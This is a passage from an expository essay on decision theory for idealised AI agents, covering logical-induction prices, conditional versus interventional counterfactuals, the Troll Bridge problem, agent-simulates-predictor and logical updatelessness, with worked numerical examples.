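In Counterfactual Mugging, M has to supply q and r, the probabilities that Omega_Predict outputs "give $100" supposing S gives or refuses. Suppose the prices are:

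| Statement | Price |
|---|---|
| S gives | 0.60 |
| S gives, and the predictor outputs "give $100" | 0.54 |
| S refuses | 0.40 |
| S refuses, and the predictor outputs "give $100" | 0.10 |

Then q = 0.54 ÷ 0.60 = 0.90 and r = 0.10 ÷ 0.40 = 0.25. Giving is worth 50 + 5,000 × 0.90 = 4,550 and refusing is worth 100 + 5,000 × 0.25 = 1,350, so the agent gives.

The cap is necessary because early prices can be nonsense. In an example from *Logical Induction*, the market prices one statement at 0.01 on day 17 and prices that statement and another together at 0.12, a ratio of 1,200%, because it hasn't yet learned how "and" works for the two statements.

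Even sensible-looking prices can break the rule that M's probabilities add up to 1. If "S gives" costs 0.60 and there are two possible lists of histories, whose joint statements cost 0.30 and 0.40, the ratios are 0.50 and about 0.67. The agent could divide both by their sum to get 0.43 and 0.57, but that only hides the disagreement between the prices. (The ratio is also very sensitive to errors when the price it divides by is near zero, as it may well be for an output the agent won't produce.)

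If there are too many histories to list, the agent can estimate expected utility directly. *Logical Induction* defines the expected value of a quantity between 0 and 1 as the average of the probabilities that the quantity exceeds each of a series of thresholds. Suppose utility is scaled to lie between 0 and 1 and, conditional on output Y, the probabilities that it exceeds 0, ¼, ½ and ¾ are 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0.2. The expected utility of Y is their average, 0.55. More thresholds give a finer estimate. This method avoids the problem of complete histories each having probability zero, because it doesn't use their probabilities.

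*Math for AI safety* (2026) describes a simpler use of the same idea. FairBot is a program that cooperates if it can prove within its budget that its opponent will cooperate. An agent that used the price of "my opponent cooperates" would instead have a degree of confidence that it could revise during the search.

### What the guarantees leave out

This is the first M covered so far that returns degrees of confidence and has theorems about them. But the theorems describe long-run behavior, and the agent has to decide on a particular day.

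The guarantees hold in the long run, but none of them limits how long that may take. *Logical Induction* says that prices are right "in a timely manner" if, for any margin you choose, the error in the nth statement's price on day n eventually stays below that margin. "Timely" only means that the market doesn't wait for the statement to be proved. Any number of days may pass before the errors stay that small, and the paper notes that it "may take a very long time".

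The criterion also does not constrain the prices on any given day. If you set every price on day 23 of a logical inductor to zero, it would still be a logical inductor, because a trader can make only a limited profit from a finite number of bad days. An agent that consulted the market on day 23 would get nothing useful from it.

Small pricing errors can also change the agent's decision. In Counterfactual Mugging, giving is better only if q − r is more than 0.01. Suppose "S gives" and "S refuses" are each priced at 0.50, and the joint statements that pair them with a favourable prediction are priced at 0.255 and 0.245. Then q = 0.51 and r = 0.49, so the agent gives. If the first joint price were half a cent lower, at 0.250, q would be 0.50 and the agent would be indifferent.

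The guarantees are also about sequences. They describe the probability the market will assign to the nth statement about a slow program when n is large, whereas a UDT agent may need a probability for a single statement about one predictor. Patterns the market has learned elsewhere should improve that probability, but no theorem guarantees that the market will have learned the relevant pattern by the day the agent needs it.

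Results can be a poor guide to whether probabilities were reasonable. Suppose statements come in blocks of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, and the statements in each block are either all true or all false, depending on whether a distant digit of pi is even. Someone who can't calculate the digits should give each statement a probability of 0.50. If a block of a billion statements turns out to be true, this person will have given 0.50 to a billion true statements, and their record will look terrible.

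*Logical Induction* says that its algorithm "does not use its resources efficiently" and calls the account "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". The algorithm assigns probabilities to statements of every kind without selecting which to focus on, whereas an agent in Counterfactual Mugging would want to spend its time on Omega_Predict. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* added in 2020 that the theory gave no useful estimates of how much computation a reasoner would need for various tasks, and no upper limits on what a reasoner with bounded resources could do.

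A bound on the error would help the agent. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) uses a bound, δ, on the gap between a predictor's computed probabilities and the exact ones they are meant to approximate. If a computed probability lies inside an interval by more than δ at each end, the exact probability lies in the interval too. An agent with q = 0.51 and r = 0.49 would only need to know that each is within 0.005 of the value it should have. According to the paper, computing power controls δ, but the paper assumes the bound rather than deriving it. The logical induction criterion can't provide a bound for a particular day, as the example of day 23 shows.

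### Other standards for limited reasoners

Other researchers have proposed standards that assume limited computing resources from the start. In *Optimal Polynomial-Time Estimators*, Kosoy (2016) considers a question that has a definite answer but is too hard to solve exactly. The answer is uncertain to a reasoner with limited computing power, so it should make sense to ask for its expected value. Kosoy makes this precise using average-case complexity theory, which studies how hard problems are on inputs drawn from some distribution rather than on the worst possible input. Kosoy proves that optimal estimators exist in some cases and that they behave in many ways like ordinary probabilities.

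This is closer to what M has to do, because M also has to answer within a limit. But average-case performance depends on which questions are likely to come up, so a builder using this approach for M would need a distribution over questions about world programs. Even then, an estimator that did well on average might be badly wrong about Omega_Predict.

*Plausibility and probability in deductive reasoning* (MacFie, 2017) models fair bets on unproved statements and, like *Logical Induction*, considers traders with limited computing resources. MacFie expects the probabilities to remain somewhat subjective. If so, two well-built agents could have different values of M for the same program, which Nesov allowed when he declined to insist on a single ideal M.

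Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023), in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, apply the standard to decisions instead of probabilities. Their agent faces a long series of decisions. Each time it picks an option, estimates the reward, and then receives the actual reward, a number between 0 and 1. It also has a collection of hypotheses, which are efficient programs that recommend an option and promise a reward. A rational agent has to meet two conditions:

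- In the long run, its estimates are on average no higher than the rewards it gets.
- If a hypothesis keeps promising more than the agent's own estimate, the agent keeps testing it by doing what it recommends. The agent may go on rejecting the hypothesis only if the rewards in these tests fall short of the promises by a total that grows without limit.

Suppose one option pays a distant binary digit of pi, which is 0 or 1, and the other pays a fixed 0.60. One hypothesis always recommends the fixed payment and predicts a reward of 0.60. Because that prediction is always correct, the agent can't keep rejecting the hypothesis and must raise its own estimates to at least 0.60. By the first condition, its average reward must then also be at least 0.60. If the agent can't predict the digit, that option pays only 0.50 on average, so the agent has to take the fixed payment nearly every time.

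If the fixed payment is 0.40, a hypothesis can recommend the digit and promise 0.45. The digit pays 0.05 more than that on average, so again the agent can't keep rejecting the hypothesis. The same holds for any promise below 0.50. The agent's estimates must therefore approach at least 0.50, and it has to learn to take the digit. It ends up treating an unpredictable digit like a fair coin, although neither condition is stated in terms of probabilities.

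The theory also handles a problem that a logically omniscient agent cannot. One option pays 0.50, and the other pays 1 if the agent's program chooses the first option and 0 otherwise. An agent that knew which option it would choose would prefer the other one, so no deterministic agent can always know the value of each option and pick the better one. An agent that meets the two conditions learns to take the 0.50, because the hypothesis that predicts 0.50 for the first option is always correct.

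Oesterheld and colleagues show that agents with limited computing power can satisfy their standard, but this standard, too, concerns the long run. They say that a theory that tells us at what odds to bet on Goldbach's conjecture "cannot exist". Their standard requires an agent to learn to bet evenly on distant binary digits of pi, but not to do so the first time. If they are right, no future theory will provide the correct value of q for a predictor that the agent meets once.

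Their agent doesn't need M because it learns only from the rewards it receives, and the theory doesn't define what reward the other option would have given. It also seeks only the reward from its present decision. Suppose it played Counterfactual Mugging many times, making a decision whenever the coin landed heads and receiving its balance from that run as its reward, scaled to between 0 and 1. Refusing would always leave it with $100 and giving would leave it with nothing, so it would learn to refuse. The $10,000 is available only in the tails runs, where the agent has no decision to make, and a UDT agent needs M to take those runs into account.

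## What does it mean to suppose an output the agent will not produce?

The mathematical intuition function, M, has to return probabilities for every output the agent might choose. But a deterministic agent's code fixes a single output for each input. If S is going to refuse in Counterfactual Mugging, "S gives" is false in the same way as "6,288 + 1,048 = 7,000", and anyone who traced the code far enough could derive a contradiction from assuming that S gives. M still has to return q, the probability of a favourable prediction supposing S gives.

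"If S returns Y" could be an ordinary if-then statement, the condition in a conditional probability, or an intervention on a model of which computations depend on which. These readings can give different numbers for the same program and lead to different decisions.

### The if-then statement

In logic, "if Y, then E" is true whenever Y is false or E is true, so its probability is P(not Y) + P(Y and E). Suppose a world program has n possible histories, exactly one of which will occur. Adding up the probabilities of "if Y, then Ei" for all n histories counts P(not Y) n times, while the probabilities of "Y and Ei" add up to P(Y). The total is

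nP(not Y) + P(Y).

For example, suppose there are two histories, and the agent gives a probability of 0.1 to returning Y, made up of 0.07 for "Y and E1" and 0.03 for "Y and E2". Then "if Y, then E1" has probability 0.97 and "if Y, then E2" has probability 0.93, for a total of 1.9. With ten histories the total would be 9.1. The probabilities M returns must add up to 1, so they can't be these.

Dividing by the total doesn't help much. It gives E1 about 0.51 and E2 about 0.49, although E1 accounts for 70% of the probability of returning Y. The less the agent expects to return Y, the closer the rescaled numbers get to an even split.

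This can change the decision in Counterfactual Mugging. Suppose the agent assigns a probability of only 0.01 to giving the $100. It thinks a favourable prediction is 90% likely in the cases where it gives and 55% likely in the cases where it refuses. The rescaled if-then probabilities are about 0.50 for q and 0.55 for r, so the agent refuses only because it already expected to refuse. In the extreme case of spurious proofs, the agent has proved that it won't return Y, so every "if Y, then E" has probability 1.

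### Conditional probability

Conditional probability is P(Y and E) ÷ P(Y), the same ratio used for a logical inductor's prices. In the example with two histories, this gives 0.7 for E1 and 0.3 for E2. The results add up to 1 whenever the agent's probabilities are coherent and P(Y) is above zero.

If P(Y) is zero, the formula divides by zero. *Functional Decision Theory*, by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, illustrates this with an agent called Eve, who faces Newcomb's problem with a predictor that is right 99% of the time. Eve follows evidential decision theory, so she judges each act by what she would expect if she learned that she had done it. If she gives both acts some probability, taking one box is worth 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000 and taking both is worth $11,000, so she takes one. But if she is certain from the start that she will take both, she can't evaluate taking one, and she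 takes both.

The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz disputes this in *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018). He points out that many people hold that conditional probabilities can be defined even when the condition has probability zero, and he sees no reason to rank an undefined value below every number. Conditional probabilities can be treated as basic instead of being defined by division, but something still has to determine their values, and it is unclear what could do so when the condition is a false statement about a program. Yudkowsky and Soares wrote that no formal definition was available for conditioning on false logical statements.

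The ratio is also sensitive to errors when P(Y) is small but not zero. If P(Y) is 0.001, an error of 0.0002 in the joint probability changes the ratio by 0.2.

The rare cases in which the agent returns Y may also be unusual in other ways. *Functional Decision Theory* gives the example of someone choosing between a $1 bill and a $100 bill. If you learned that she had taken the $1, you might guess that she had a good reason, such as a stranger nearby paying $1,000 for $1 bills. That inference is sensible, but it doesn't mean that taking the $1 would make her rich.

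### Exploring at random

A common remedy is to have the agent explore by occasionally ignoring its calculations and choosing at random. An agent that does this 2% of the time, with two outputs equally likely, returns each output at least 1% of the time. No output then has probability zero, and the agent gains experience of them all.

A random act may have different consequences from a deliberate one. Suppose an agent plays Newcomb's problem many times and normally takes both boxes. The predictor foresees the agent's deliberate choices but not its random ones. Whenever the agent takes one box at random, that box is empty, because the predictor expected it to take both. In the agent's experience, taking one box pays nothing and taking both pays $1,000, so it goes on taking both. A deliberate policy of taking one box would have paid $1,000,000 each time. The agent's conditional probabilities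 are correct about its history, but they don't predict what it would get by deliberately taking one box.

Exploration can also be disastrous. In *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* (2021), Abram Demski notes that an agent forced to explore would eventually press a button that destroys the world. If it had a 1% chance of pressing the button at each decision, it would almost certainly do so within a thousand decisions. Demski prefers agents that experiment only when they expect the information to be worth the risk.

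### The Troll Bridge problem

Demski's *Troll Bridge*, which credits its results to Sam Eisenstat, describes a problem in which conditioning seems to fail even though the agent knows exactly how the world works. A troll will blow up a bridge if the agent crosses it "for a dumb reason". Crossing safely is worth 10, being blown up is worth −10, and not crossing is worth 0.

In one version, the agent searches for proofs in PA, and the troll blows up the bridge if the agent crosses and PA is inconsistent. This is the problem from *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* told as a story, with different payoffs. As before, the agent proves that the risky option, here crossing, ends badly. Demski objects to the agent's certainty that the bridge would blow up, but not to its staying put, because such an agent can't prove that its logic is consistent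 and has no way to weigh the risk.

The version with probabilities is harder to excuse. The agent gives probability 1 to everything provable and 0 to everything refutable, and it follows these rules:

- If P(cross) = 0, cross.
- If P(stay) = 0, stay.
- Otherwise, take the act with the higher conditional expected utility, and stay if there is a tie.

The opening two rules are a form of the chicken rule, and they ensure that the agent never has to divide by zero. The troll blows up the bridge only if the agent crosses because P(cross) = 0. The agent can then reason as follows:

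1. Suppose there is a proof that crossing yields −10.
2. Suppose also that the agent crosses.
3. The agent can't have crossed because crossing had the higher expected utility. Given the proof, that expected utility would be −10, and staying is worth 0. So it must have crossed because P(cross) = 0.
4. The troll therefore blows up the bridge, and crossing yields −10.
5. So if there is a proof that crossing yields −10, then crossing does yield −10.
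6. By Löb's theorem, there is such a proof.

The agent therefore values crossing at −10 and stays where it is.

The proof works whatever the loss is, even for an agent with probabilities. If being blown up lost the agent only a millionth of a unit, it would still stay and give up 10. One would expect it to take a calculated risk instead, since with a 1% chance of crossing for the dumb reason, crossing would be worth 0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 10 = 9.8.

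Random exploration doesn't solve the problem, because a troll that punishes dumb reasons would also punish crossing at random. At step 3 the agent must then have crossed either by exploring or because P(cross) = 0, and the troll blows up the bridge in both cases. Demski also says, without giving the proof, that an exploring agent using a logical inductor can cross successfully for a long time and then stop when it discovers this argument.

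By contrast, an agent that learns only from rewards and never proves anything may have no trouble. If it starts out expecting crossing to be good, it crosses, gets 10 and keeps crossing. If it starts out pessimistic and the troll punishes exploration, it may never learn to cross. Its behavior depends on its initial beliefs, whereas the agent that reasons logically refuses to cross regardless of what it believed at the start.

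### Is the agent making a mistake?

One reader of *Troll Bridge* thought the proof-searching agent's reasoning was sane, because only an inconsistent system could prove that crossing is safe.

Demski replied with an example from chess. You see a queen sacrifice that forces checkmate in four moves. You reason that only poor players put their queen in danger, that a poor player would bungle the checkmate, and that you should therefore not play the move. This is a bad way to evaluate a move, because you imagine a move to find out whether it is good.

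The reader pointed out that someone whose skill varies from day to day may be right to avoid moves that are risky for a weak player. Demski conceded this, but he still thought it was crazy to judge a move dumb only because you expect to play badly after making such a dumb move. He granted that the proof-searching agent might be sane by this standard, since it can never be sure that crossing is safe. This defense doesn't apply to the agent with probabilities, because only the circular argument makes it certain that crossing is bad.

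Another reader said that the agent's conclusion is correct for an observer but not for the agent. Someone who knows the agent's code and sees it start to cross should infer that its reasoning has gone wrong and expect an explosion. The agent is choosing what to do, so it should consider only what its choice would bring about. Demski agreed that this was the problem he was describing.

Another suggestion was that the agent could stop thinking before it finds the proof. Demski answered that the proof is short, so the agent would have to stop very early, when its probabilities might still be nonsense. It would also need some way to decide which thoughts to avoid, and evidential decision theory doesn't supply one.

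The agent can't drop the chicken rule either, because that would bring back the spurious proofs the rule was meant to prevent. Demski calls this a "catch-22". He leaves open the possibility that the problem is too hard and that logical agents will always be vulnerable to it.

### Intervening on a model

Demski also calls Troll Bridge "the real smoking lesion", after an older puzzle. In that puzzle, a lesion makes people enjoy smoking and usually gives them cancer, but smoking itself is harmless. An agent that conditions on smoking finds that smokers are more likely to have cancer, so it gives up the pleasure of smoking without lowering its risk of cancer. Many people think the agent should consider only what smoking causes.

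The computer scientist Judea Pearl's "do" operator makes this distinction precise. It applies to variables connected by arrows from cause to effect. To intervene on a variable, you set its value, recalculate everything downstream of it, and leave the rest unchanged. Setting "smokes" to true doesn't change the probability of the lesion, since the arrow runs from the lesion to smoking.

Causal decision theory intervenes on the agent's physical act. McAllister's counterfactual accuracy condition similarly changes one run's output and holds everything else fixed. In Newcomb's problem, this leaves the probability p of a full box unchanged. Taking one box is then worth 1,000,000p and taking both is worth 1,000,000p + 1,000, so the agent takes both whatever p is.

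Functional decision theory intervenes on the output of the agent's decision function instead. Because the predictor has modelled that function, the intervention changes both the act and the prediction. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, taking one box has an expected payoff of $990,000 and taking both has an expected payoff of $11,000.

If M worked like this, M(f, E) would be the probability of the histories E after an intervention that sets the agent's policy to f. These probabilities add up to 1. The calculation never divides by the probability of f, so M(f, E) is defined even when the agent is certain it won't follow f. Troll Bridge also becomes easy if the model has no arrow from the agent's output to the soundness of its logic. Setting the output to "cross" then leaves the chance of unsound logic at 1%, and crossing is worth 9.8.

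### Where does the model come from?

The intervention is simple once someone has drawn the arrows, but there is no agreed method for drawing them. In Counterfactual Mugging, the model needs an arrow from S's output on "heads" to Omega_Predict's output, and it must specify how strong that connection is. Without the arrow, q equals r and the agent refuses to pay. A builder who supplies the arrow, as with the labelled oracle calls suggested under Dai's post, has already done much of M's work.

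Yudkowsky and Soares would like an operator that takes any mathematical statement and returns the probabilities that would hold if it were true, such as the probability of the Riemann hypothesis if the twin prime conjecture were false. They don't know how to define one, so *Functional Decision Theory* requires the model as an input. The paper notes that Pearl explained how to infer causal structure from observation and experiment, but nobody has done the same for other kinds of dependence. It calls this "perhaps the largest open problem" for the theory. *Cheating Death in Damascus* likewise says that functional decision theory will need a theory of "logical counterfactuals and algorithmic similarity".

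Yudkowsky and Soares find that an agent can't avoid impossible suppositions by asking what would happen if it used a different decision function. The predictor in Newcomb's problem has modelled the agent's actual function, so the agent must still imagine the predictor responding as if that function behaved differently.

They consider the difficulty technical rather than philosophical, because mathematicians can reason about unproved statements that may turn out to be false. Schwarz is less optimistic, because mathematicians who suppose something false in order to refute it accept whatever follows, including contradictions. If supposing an impossible output worked that way, the closed box would be both empty and full, and would also contain a round square. He also asks whether an agent that supposes a different output in one decision problem may hold its outputs in other problems fixed.

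That question is hard to answer without a model of the dependences. Schwarz also objects that the revised probabilities may no longer be coherent, because the agent stays certain of axioms that refute the supposition. This objection is less damaging to M, since a logical inductor's prices on a given day aren't fully coherent either. But it does count against the paper's claim that a standard theorem about expected utility carries over to the theory, because the theorem assumes coherence.

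*Operationalizing FDT*, a proposal online by March 2026, describes a way to build the model. You start with an intuitive guess about which logical facts cause which, and draw it as arrows between them. The arrows imply that, for some pairs of facts, learning one should not change your probability for the other once you know certain other facts. You check whether your probabilities fit this pattern, and revise the arrows until the two match.

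The check doesn't work for facts you already know, because their probabilities are near 0 or 1 and no longer vary together. The proposed fix is to return to an earlier state of knowledge, such as a logical inductor's prices from an earlier day. Alternatively, one could treat two facts as connected if their shortest proofs share structure. In the comments, one reader asked whether this could detect facts that make each other less likely, and another answered that a proof of one fact can't make the other harder to prove. That is true, but M still has to determine whether giving the $100 makes a favourable prediction more or less likely.

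The proposal also considers what the intervention should do with things the agent has already observed. In a problem called Parfit's hitchhiker, a driver rescues you from the desert only if she predicts that you will pay her once you reach town. When you arrive, you know that she rescued you, but the rescue is downstream of your decision to pay. In another problem, you find a proof that exactly one of two things will happen: you will die soon, or you will burn $10. Burning the money doesn't affect whether you die. The results depend on two choices:

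| | Keep observations downstream of the decision | Forget them |
|---|---|---|
| Cut the arrows leading into the decision | Doesn't pay the driver | Pays the driver, doesn't burn the $10 |
| Leave those arrows in place | Doesn't pay the driver (ordinary conditioning) | Pays the driver, burns the $10 |

The entries in the left column assume the agent made no earlier commitment. The proposal favours forgetting but leaves open whether to cut the arrows. A UDT agent never updates on its observations, so for M the choice is mainly between the two rows. According to the proposal, a proper formalisation would have to replace the intuitive guess it starts from.

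### Why Dai prefers conditioning

Soares said he and Yudkowsky didn't call their theory UDT because Dai didn't endorse its focus on causal graphs and, as far as Soares remembered, was "holding out for" an approach based on conditioning a logically uncertain distribution. Soares thought this was also one reason Dai declined to be a co-author. Soares had tried to make the paper's formalism general enough to include Dai's approach, and the paper mentions an evidential version in a footnote.

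Dai later explained on the forum that he favored conditioning because it seemed "simpler / more elegant" to him and he knew of no compelling argument for the causal approach. He admitted that evidential versions of UDT had unresolved problems and was glad for people to explore the causal approach, but he wasn't convinced it would solve them.

Dai also explained why the distribution must represent logical uncertainty. An agent that conditions on "I make this decision" needs to specify what "I" refers to. Dai replaced the phrase with "source code X outputs Y", which is a mathematical statement. The agent can condition on it only while unsure whether the statement is true.

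Conditioning is practical because it needs no separate model of dependence. If the agent's joint probabilities reflect a link between S and Omega_Predict, its conditional probabilities do too, whether or not a graph of dependencies includes it. But the conditional probabilities also reflect whatever an output would reveal about the agent, which causes the trouble in Troll Bridge.

### Can the two approaches be combined?

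In *My Current Take on Counterfactuals*, Demski tried to keep the advantages of both. He claims that if an agent's estimate of what an act would yield differs from its expectation conditional on that act, someone can offer it bets on which it is sure to lose. He concludes that the two numbers should be equal, but that the agent shouldn't calculate one from the other.

Suppose that in Troll Bridge the agent's estimate for crossing and its conditional expectation are both 10. Step 1 of the argument supposes a proof that crossing yields −10. This lowers the conditional expectation to −10, but the estimate can remain at 10. The agent might then have crossed because it expected to gain 10, which isn't a dumb reason, so step 3 fails. Without step 3 the proof doesn't exist, and both numbers stay at 10.

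The agent also has to learn good estimates. Demski considers repeated rounds of Newcomb's problem with $1 in one box, either $10 or nothing in the other, and a perfect predictor. On one hypothesis, the agent's choice makes no difference to what is in the box. If the agent is equally likely to take one box or both, then on this hypothesis taking one box is worth $5 on average and taking both is worth $6. On a rival hypothesis, taking one box is worth $10 and taking both is worth $1. Suppose the agent takes one box and gets $10. This matches the rival hypothesis, but it is also consistent with the first, which implies that taking both would have paid $11. Nothing the agent observes will ever refute that implication.

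If bets were refunded whenever the act didn't happen, only bets about the act the agent actually takes would pay out, and the rival hypothesis would win every round. But the usual way to build such a bet in a logical inductor uses the price of "the agent crosses and gets 10", which falls to zero if there is a proof that crossing yields −10. The Troll Bridge problem would then return. Demski therefore wants a refundable bet whose price doesn't have to fall when such a proof exists, which means rejecting the ratio formula as the definition of conditional probability. He had not constructed one when he wrote the post.

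In the comments on *Troll Bridge*, a reader worried that an agent of this kind would have to trust an estimate it had already proved wrong. Demski replied that he was making this sacrifice to solve the problem, and that an agent that worked as he intended would never find such a proof.

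## Does more reasoning before deciding always help?

A larger computing budget usually makes the mathematical intuition function, M, more accurate, but the agent can lose money as a result if a predictor is responding to what it would do with the extra information. It is a standard result in decision theory that free information never lowers the expected value of a choice, because the agent can always ignore it. That result assumes that nobody else is responding to what the agent would do with the information.

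### Agent simulates predictor

In the usual version of Newcomb's problem, the predictor can compute far more than the agent. The computer scientist Gary Drescher described a version in which the agent has more computing power than the predictor. The predictor relies on a general understanding of the agent's decision theory and of how much the agent can compute, rather than simulating the agent in detail. The agent has time to simulate the predictor from start to finish and find out whether the closed box is full.

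Suppose M starts with only a rough estimate that the predictor is usually right. It assigns probability 0.95 to the box being full if the agent takes one box, and 0.05 if the agent takes both. Taking one box is then worth 0.95 × $1,000,000 = $950,000, and taking both is worth 0.05 × $1,000,000 + $1,000 = $51,000. If the agent decided now, it would take one box.

But M has computing time left, so it simulates the predictor. The simulation returns an answer, and M gives that answer probability 1 whichever output it supposes.

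| What M has worked out | Taking one box | Taking both |
|---|---|---|
| The predictor is usually right | $950,000 | $51,000 |
| The closed box is full | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |
| The closed box is empty | $0 | $1,000 |

Taking both boxes yields $1,000 more in each of the last two rows, so the agent takes both whatever the simulation shows. The predictor can foresee this without running the agent, because it only has to know that the agent has enough compute to run the simulation. It therefore leaves the closed box empty, the simulation correctly shows this, and the agent takes both boxes for $1,000. If the predictor knew that the agent would decide before simulating, the agent would get $1,000,000.

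M's later probabilities are more accurate than the 0.95 and 0.05 it started with, so M has made no mistake, but they no longer show any connection between the agent's output and the prediction. An M based on intervention would keep the connection only if its model had an arrow from the agent's output to the prediction.

Simulating the predictor is much like playing Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes. UDT handles transparent boxes because what the agent sees arrives in its input X, which M does not treat as evidence. But the result of a simulation doesn't arrive in X, because M produces it while evaluating the outputs. So an agent that doesn't update on its observations can still, in effect, update on its calculations. In *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory*, Garrabrant (2017) lists the lack of updatelessness about computations as one of the two obstacles, and believes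 that both are general enough to arise outside logical induction.

The same thing can happen to an agent that searches for proofs. Suppose the agent searches for a very long time in PA, and the predictor searches for less time in ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory. ZFC can prove that everything PA proves about numbers is true. The predictor fills the box only if it proves that the agent will take one box. The agent looks for a proof that some output yields $1,001,000, then for a proof that some output yields $1,000,000, and so on down, and acts on the first proof it finds.

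PA can trace the predictor's search step by step, so the agent can prove whether the box is full. If it is full, the agent proves that taking both boxes yields $1,001,000, so it takes both. If it is empty, the best result the agent can prove is $1,000 for taking both, so it still takes both. ZFC has a short proof that the agent takes both boxes in either case, so the predictor leaves the box empty.

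Now let the agent make a limited search in ZFC while the predictor searches PA for as long as it needs. The agent can no longer trace the predictor, but ZFC gives it a short proof that the predictor will fill the box exactly when the agent takes one box. The agent takes one box and gets the million. It does better with less computing time and a better general understanding of the predictor. (PA can't prove that ZFC is consistent, so one could argue that the agent in the first case has no reason to trust the predictor and is right to take both.)

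### Is the problem fair?

The objection that the predictor penalises the agent for being powerful, and not for what it chooses, is reasonable for a related puzzle. In that puzzle, the predictor runs the agent for a fixed number of steps and assumes that it will take both boxes if it hasn't finished by then, so an agent that takes one box after thinking for longer than that gets nothing.

That complaint is weaker when applied to Drescher's problem. In a long series of rounds, the predictor could be a logical inductor that has seen all the earlier ones. If the agent keeps taking one box, the predictor learns to expect this, so only the agent's policy matters, not its code or how long it thinks.

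An agent that always takes one box is easy to predict, however much computing power it has. This answers another objection, that nobody can reliably predict an agent that can simulate them, since the agent could compute the prediction and do the opposite. An agent that did so would be choosing to be hard to predict.

### A coin made of mathematics

Counterfactual Mugging can produce the same reversal if Omega, a perfect predictor, replaces the coin with a logical coin, such as the parity of a distant digit of pi. If the digit is even, Omega asks the agent for $100. If the digit is odd, Omega gives the agent $10,000, provided the agent would have paid had it been even.

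Let p be M's probability that the digit is odd. Refusing is worth nothing, and paying is worth

10,000p − 100(1 − p) = 10,100p − 100.

| M's probability that the digit is odd | Value of paying |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | $4,950 |
| 0.1 | $910 |
| 0.0099 | about $0 |
| 0.001 | −$89.90 |
| 0 | −$100 |

The sign changes at p = 100 ÷ 10,100, or about 0.0099. An agent that has calculated nothing about the digit should pay, and so should one with fairly strong evidence that the digit is even. Once M has computed that the digit is even, the agent refuses.

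With an ordinary coin, the two factors of 1/2 in the calculation are world weights, which more thinking doesn't change. With a logical coin, a single world program computes the digit, and p comes from M, so p can change as the agent thinks longer. The same agent, with the same preferences and input, may therefore pay if it has a second to think and refuse if it has an hour.

Before M calculates the digit, the agent can see that its later refusal would cost it $4,950 in expectation. If it expected to play this game, it would have a reason to avoid calculating the digit, or to rewrite itself so that the calculation made no difference. But it would want to know the digit if someone also offered it a bet on whether the digit is odd or even.

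### What does Omega imagine?

An agent that can calculate the digit might seem able to do even better. If the digit is odd, the agent can adopt a policy of paying, which costs nothing because Omega will never ask. If the digit is even, it can refuse. It would then collect $10,000 half the time and never lose $100.

*Doubts about Updatelessness* examines whether this works for a universal inductor, a logical inductor that starts with no list of theorems and learns about mathematics when someone conditions its probabilities on theorems. Once such an inductor has run long enough and seen enough of the early digits, it will be nearly certain of the distant digit and adopt the policy just described. Whether the policy earns anything depends on how Omega works out what the agent would have done if the digit had been even.

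Suppose the digit is odd. Omega finds the places where the agent's code calculates the digit, changes the answer to "even", and runs the code from there. If the agent's inductor relies mainly on traders that calculate pi in recognisable ways, the altered inductor assigns a high probability to "even" and the simulated agent refuses to pay, so the real agent gets nothing. But some traders might use an encrypted method, or one nobody has invented yet, and Omega would miss them. An agent whose inductor relies mainly on those traders still assigns a high probability to "odd", adopts the policy of paying, and collects the prize.

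So two agents that are equally sure of the digit can get different rewards because they calculated it differently. Omega can't avoid this by changing every fact connected with the digit, because the connections spread through the rest of mathematics. *Doubts about Updatelessness* concludes that the game is unfair, and that such problems are more about controlling the predictor's computation than about caring about mathematically impossible worlds.

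This is a serious objection to the game with a logical coin, but it doesn't affect Drescher's problem. His predictor only has to predict what the agent will actually do, not what it would do if mathematics were different.

The post also gives a condition under which more information does help. Suppose Omega's game depends on a random bit, with a $2 prize and a $1 payment. The agent may first look at a second bit, which is equally likely to be 0 or 1 and matches the first bit 75% of the time.

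If the agent doesn't look, paying is worth ½ × 2 − ½ × 1 = $0.50. If it looks and sees the encouraging value, paying is worth 0.75 × 2 − 0.25 × 1 = $1.25. If it sees the discouraging value, paying is worth 0.25 × 2 − 0.75 × 1 = −$0.25, so it should refuse. Looking is therefore worth ½ × 1.25 = $0.625, which is $0.125 more than not looking.

This holds only if Omega keeps the second bit the same when imagining that the first had come out differently. If Omega changes the second bit too, the agent should settle its policy before looking. More generally, an agent does best to learn everything that the predictor will hold fixed, then choose a policy for the rest. The proof uses ordinary probability and doesn't quite carry over to logical induction. The agent also has to know what the predictor will hold fixed, which is hard to say when the predictor imagines a world where a digit of pi is different.

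### Logical updatelessness

An agent is logically updateless if it treats the results of its own calculations as UDT treats observations. It may calculate the digit and use the answer, but only in the way it would have chosen before it knew the answer.

An agent has to choose its policy before it does the harder calculations. It can't put off all calculation, since choosing is itself a calculation, but it can choose with a small, fixed amount of computing. The results of any calculations beyond that limit then count as observations, and the policy specifies what to do for each result they might have. Since a program can carry out those calculations and respond to the results, choosing a policy amounts to choosing a program to run later.

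In an October 2017 post, *Logical Updatelessness as a Robust Delegation Problem*, Garrabrant explained why this is harder than ignoring a coin flip. In the simple models where updatelessness is well defined, the agent knows all of logic from the start and later learns only empirical facts. Its first self is as capable as any later one, so it can pick a complete policy that later selves follow without thinking. When an agent learns logic as it goes, its later self is more capable. The early self has to hand control to a program it doesn't fully understand and make sure the program still serves its purposes. Garrabrant grouped this with the problem of a person trying to direct a more powerful AI.

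### Letting an early market choose

Demski worked out a version of this idea for logical inductors in *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* (2017). *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* had already used the name "policy selection", and Demski's addition was to have the agent choose its policy using an early state of its beliefs.

Suppose the agent has to act on day n. It first runs the inductor to a much earlier day, f(n), and uses those prices to estimate the value of each policy on a list. Each policy is a program that takes the day-n prices as input and returns an action. The agent picks the policy with the highest estimate, runs the inductor on to day n, and takes the action the policy returns.

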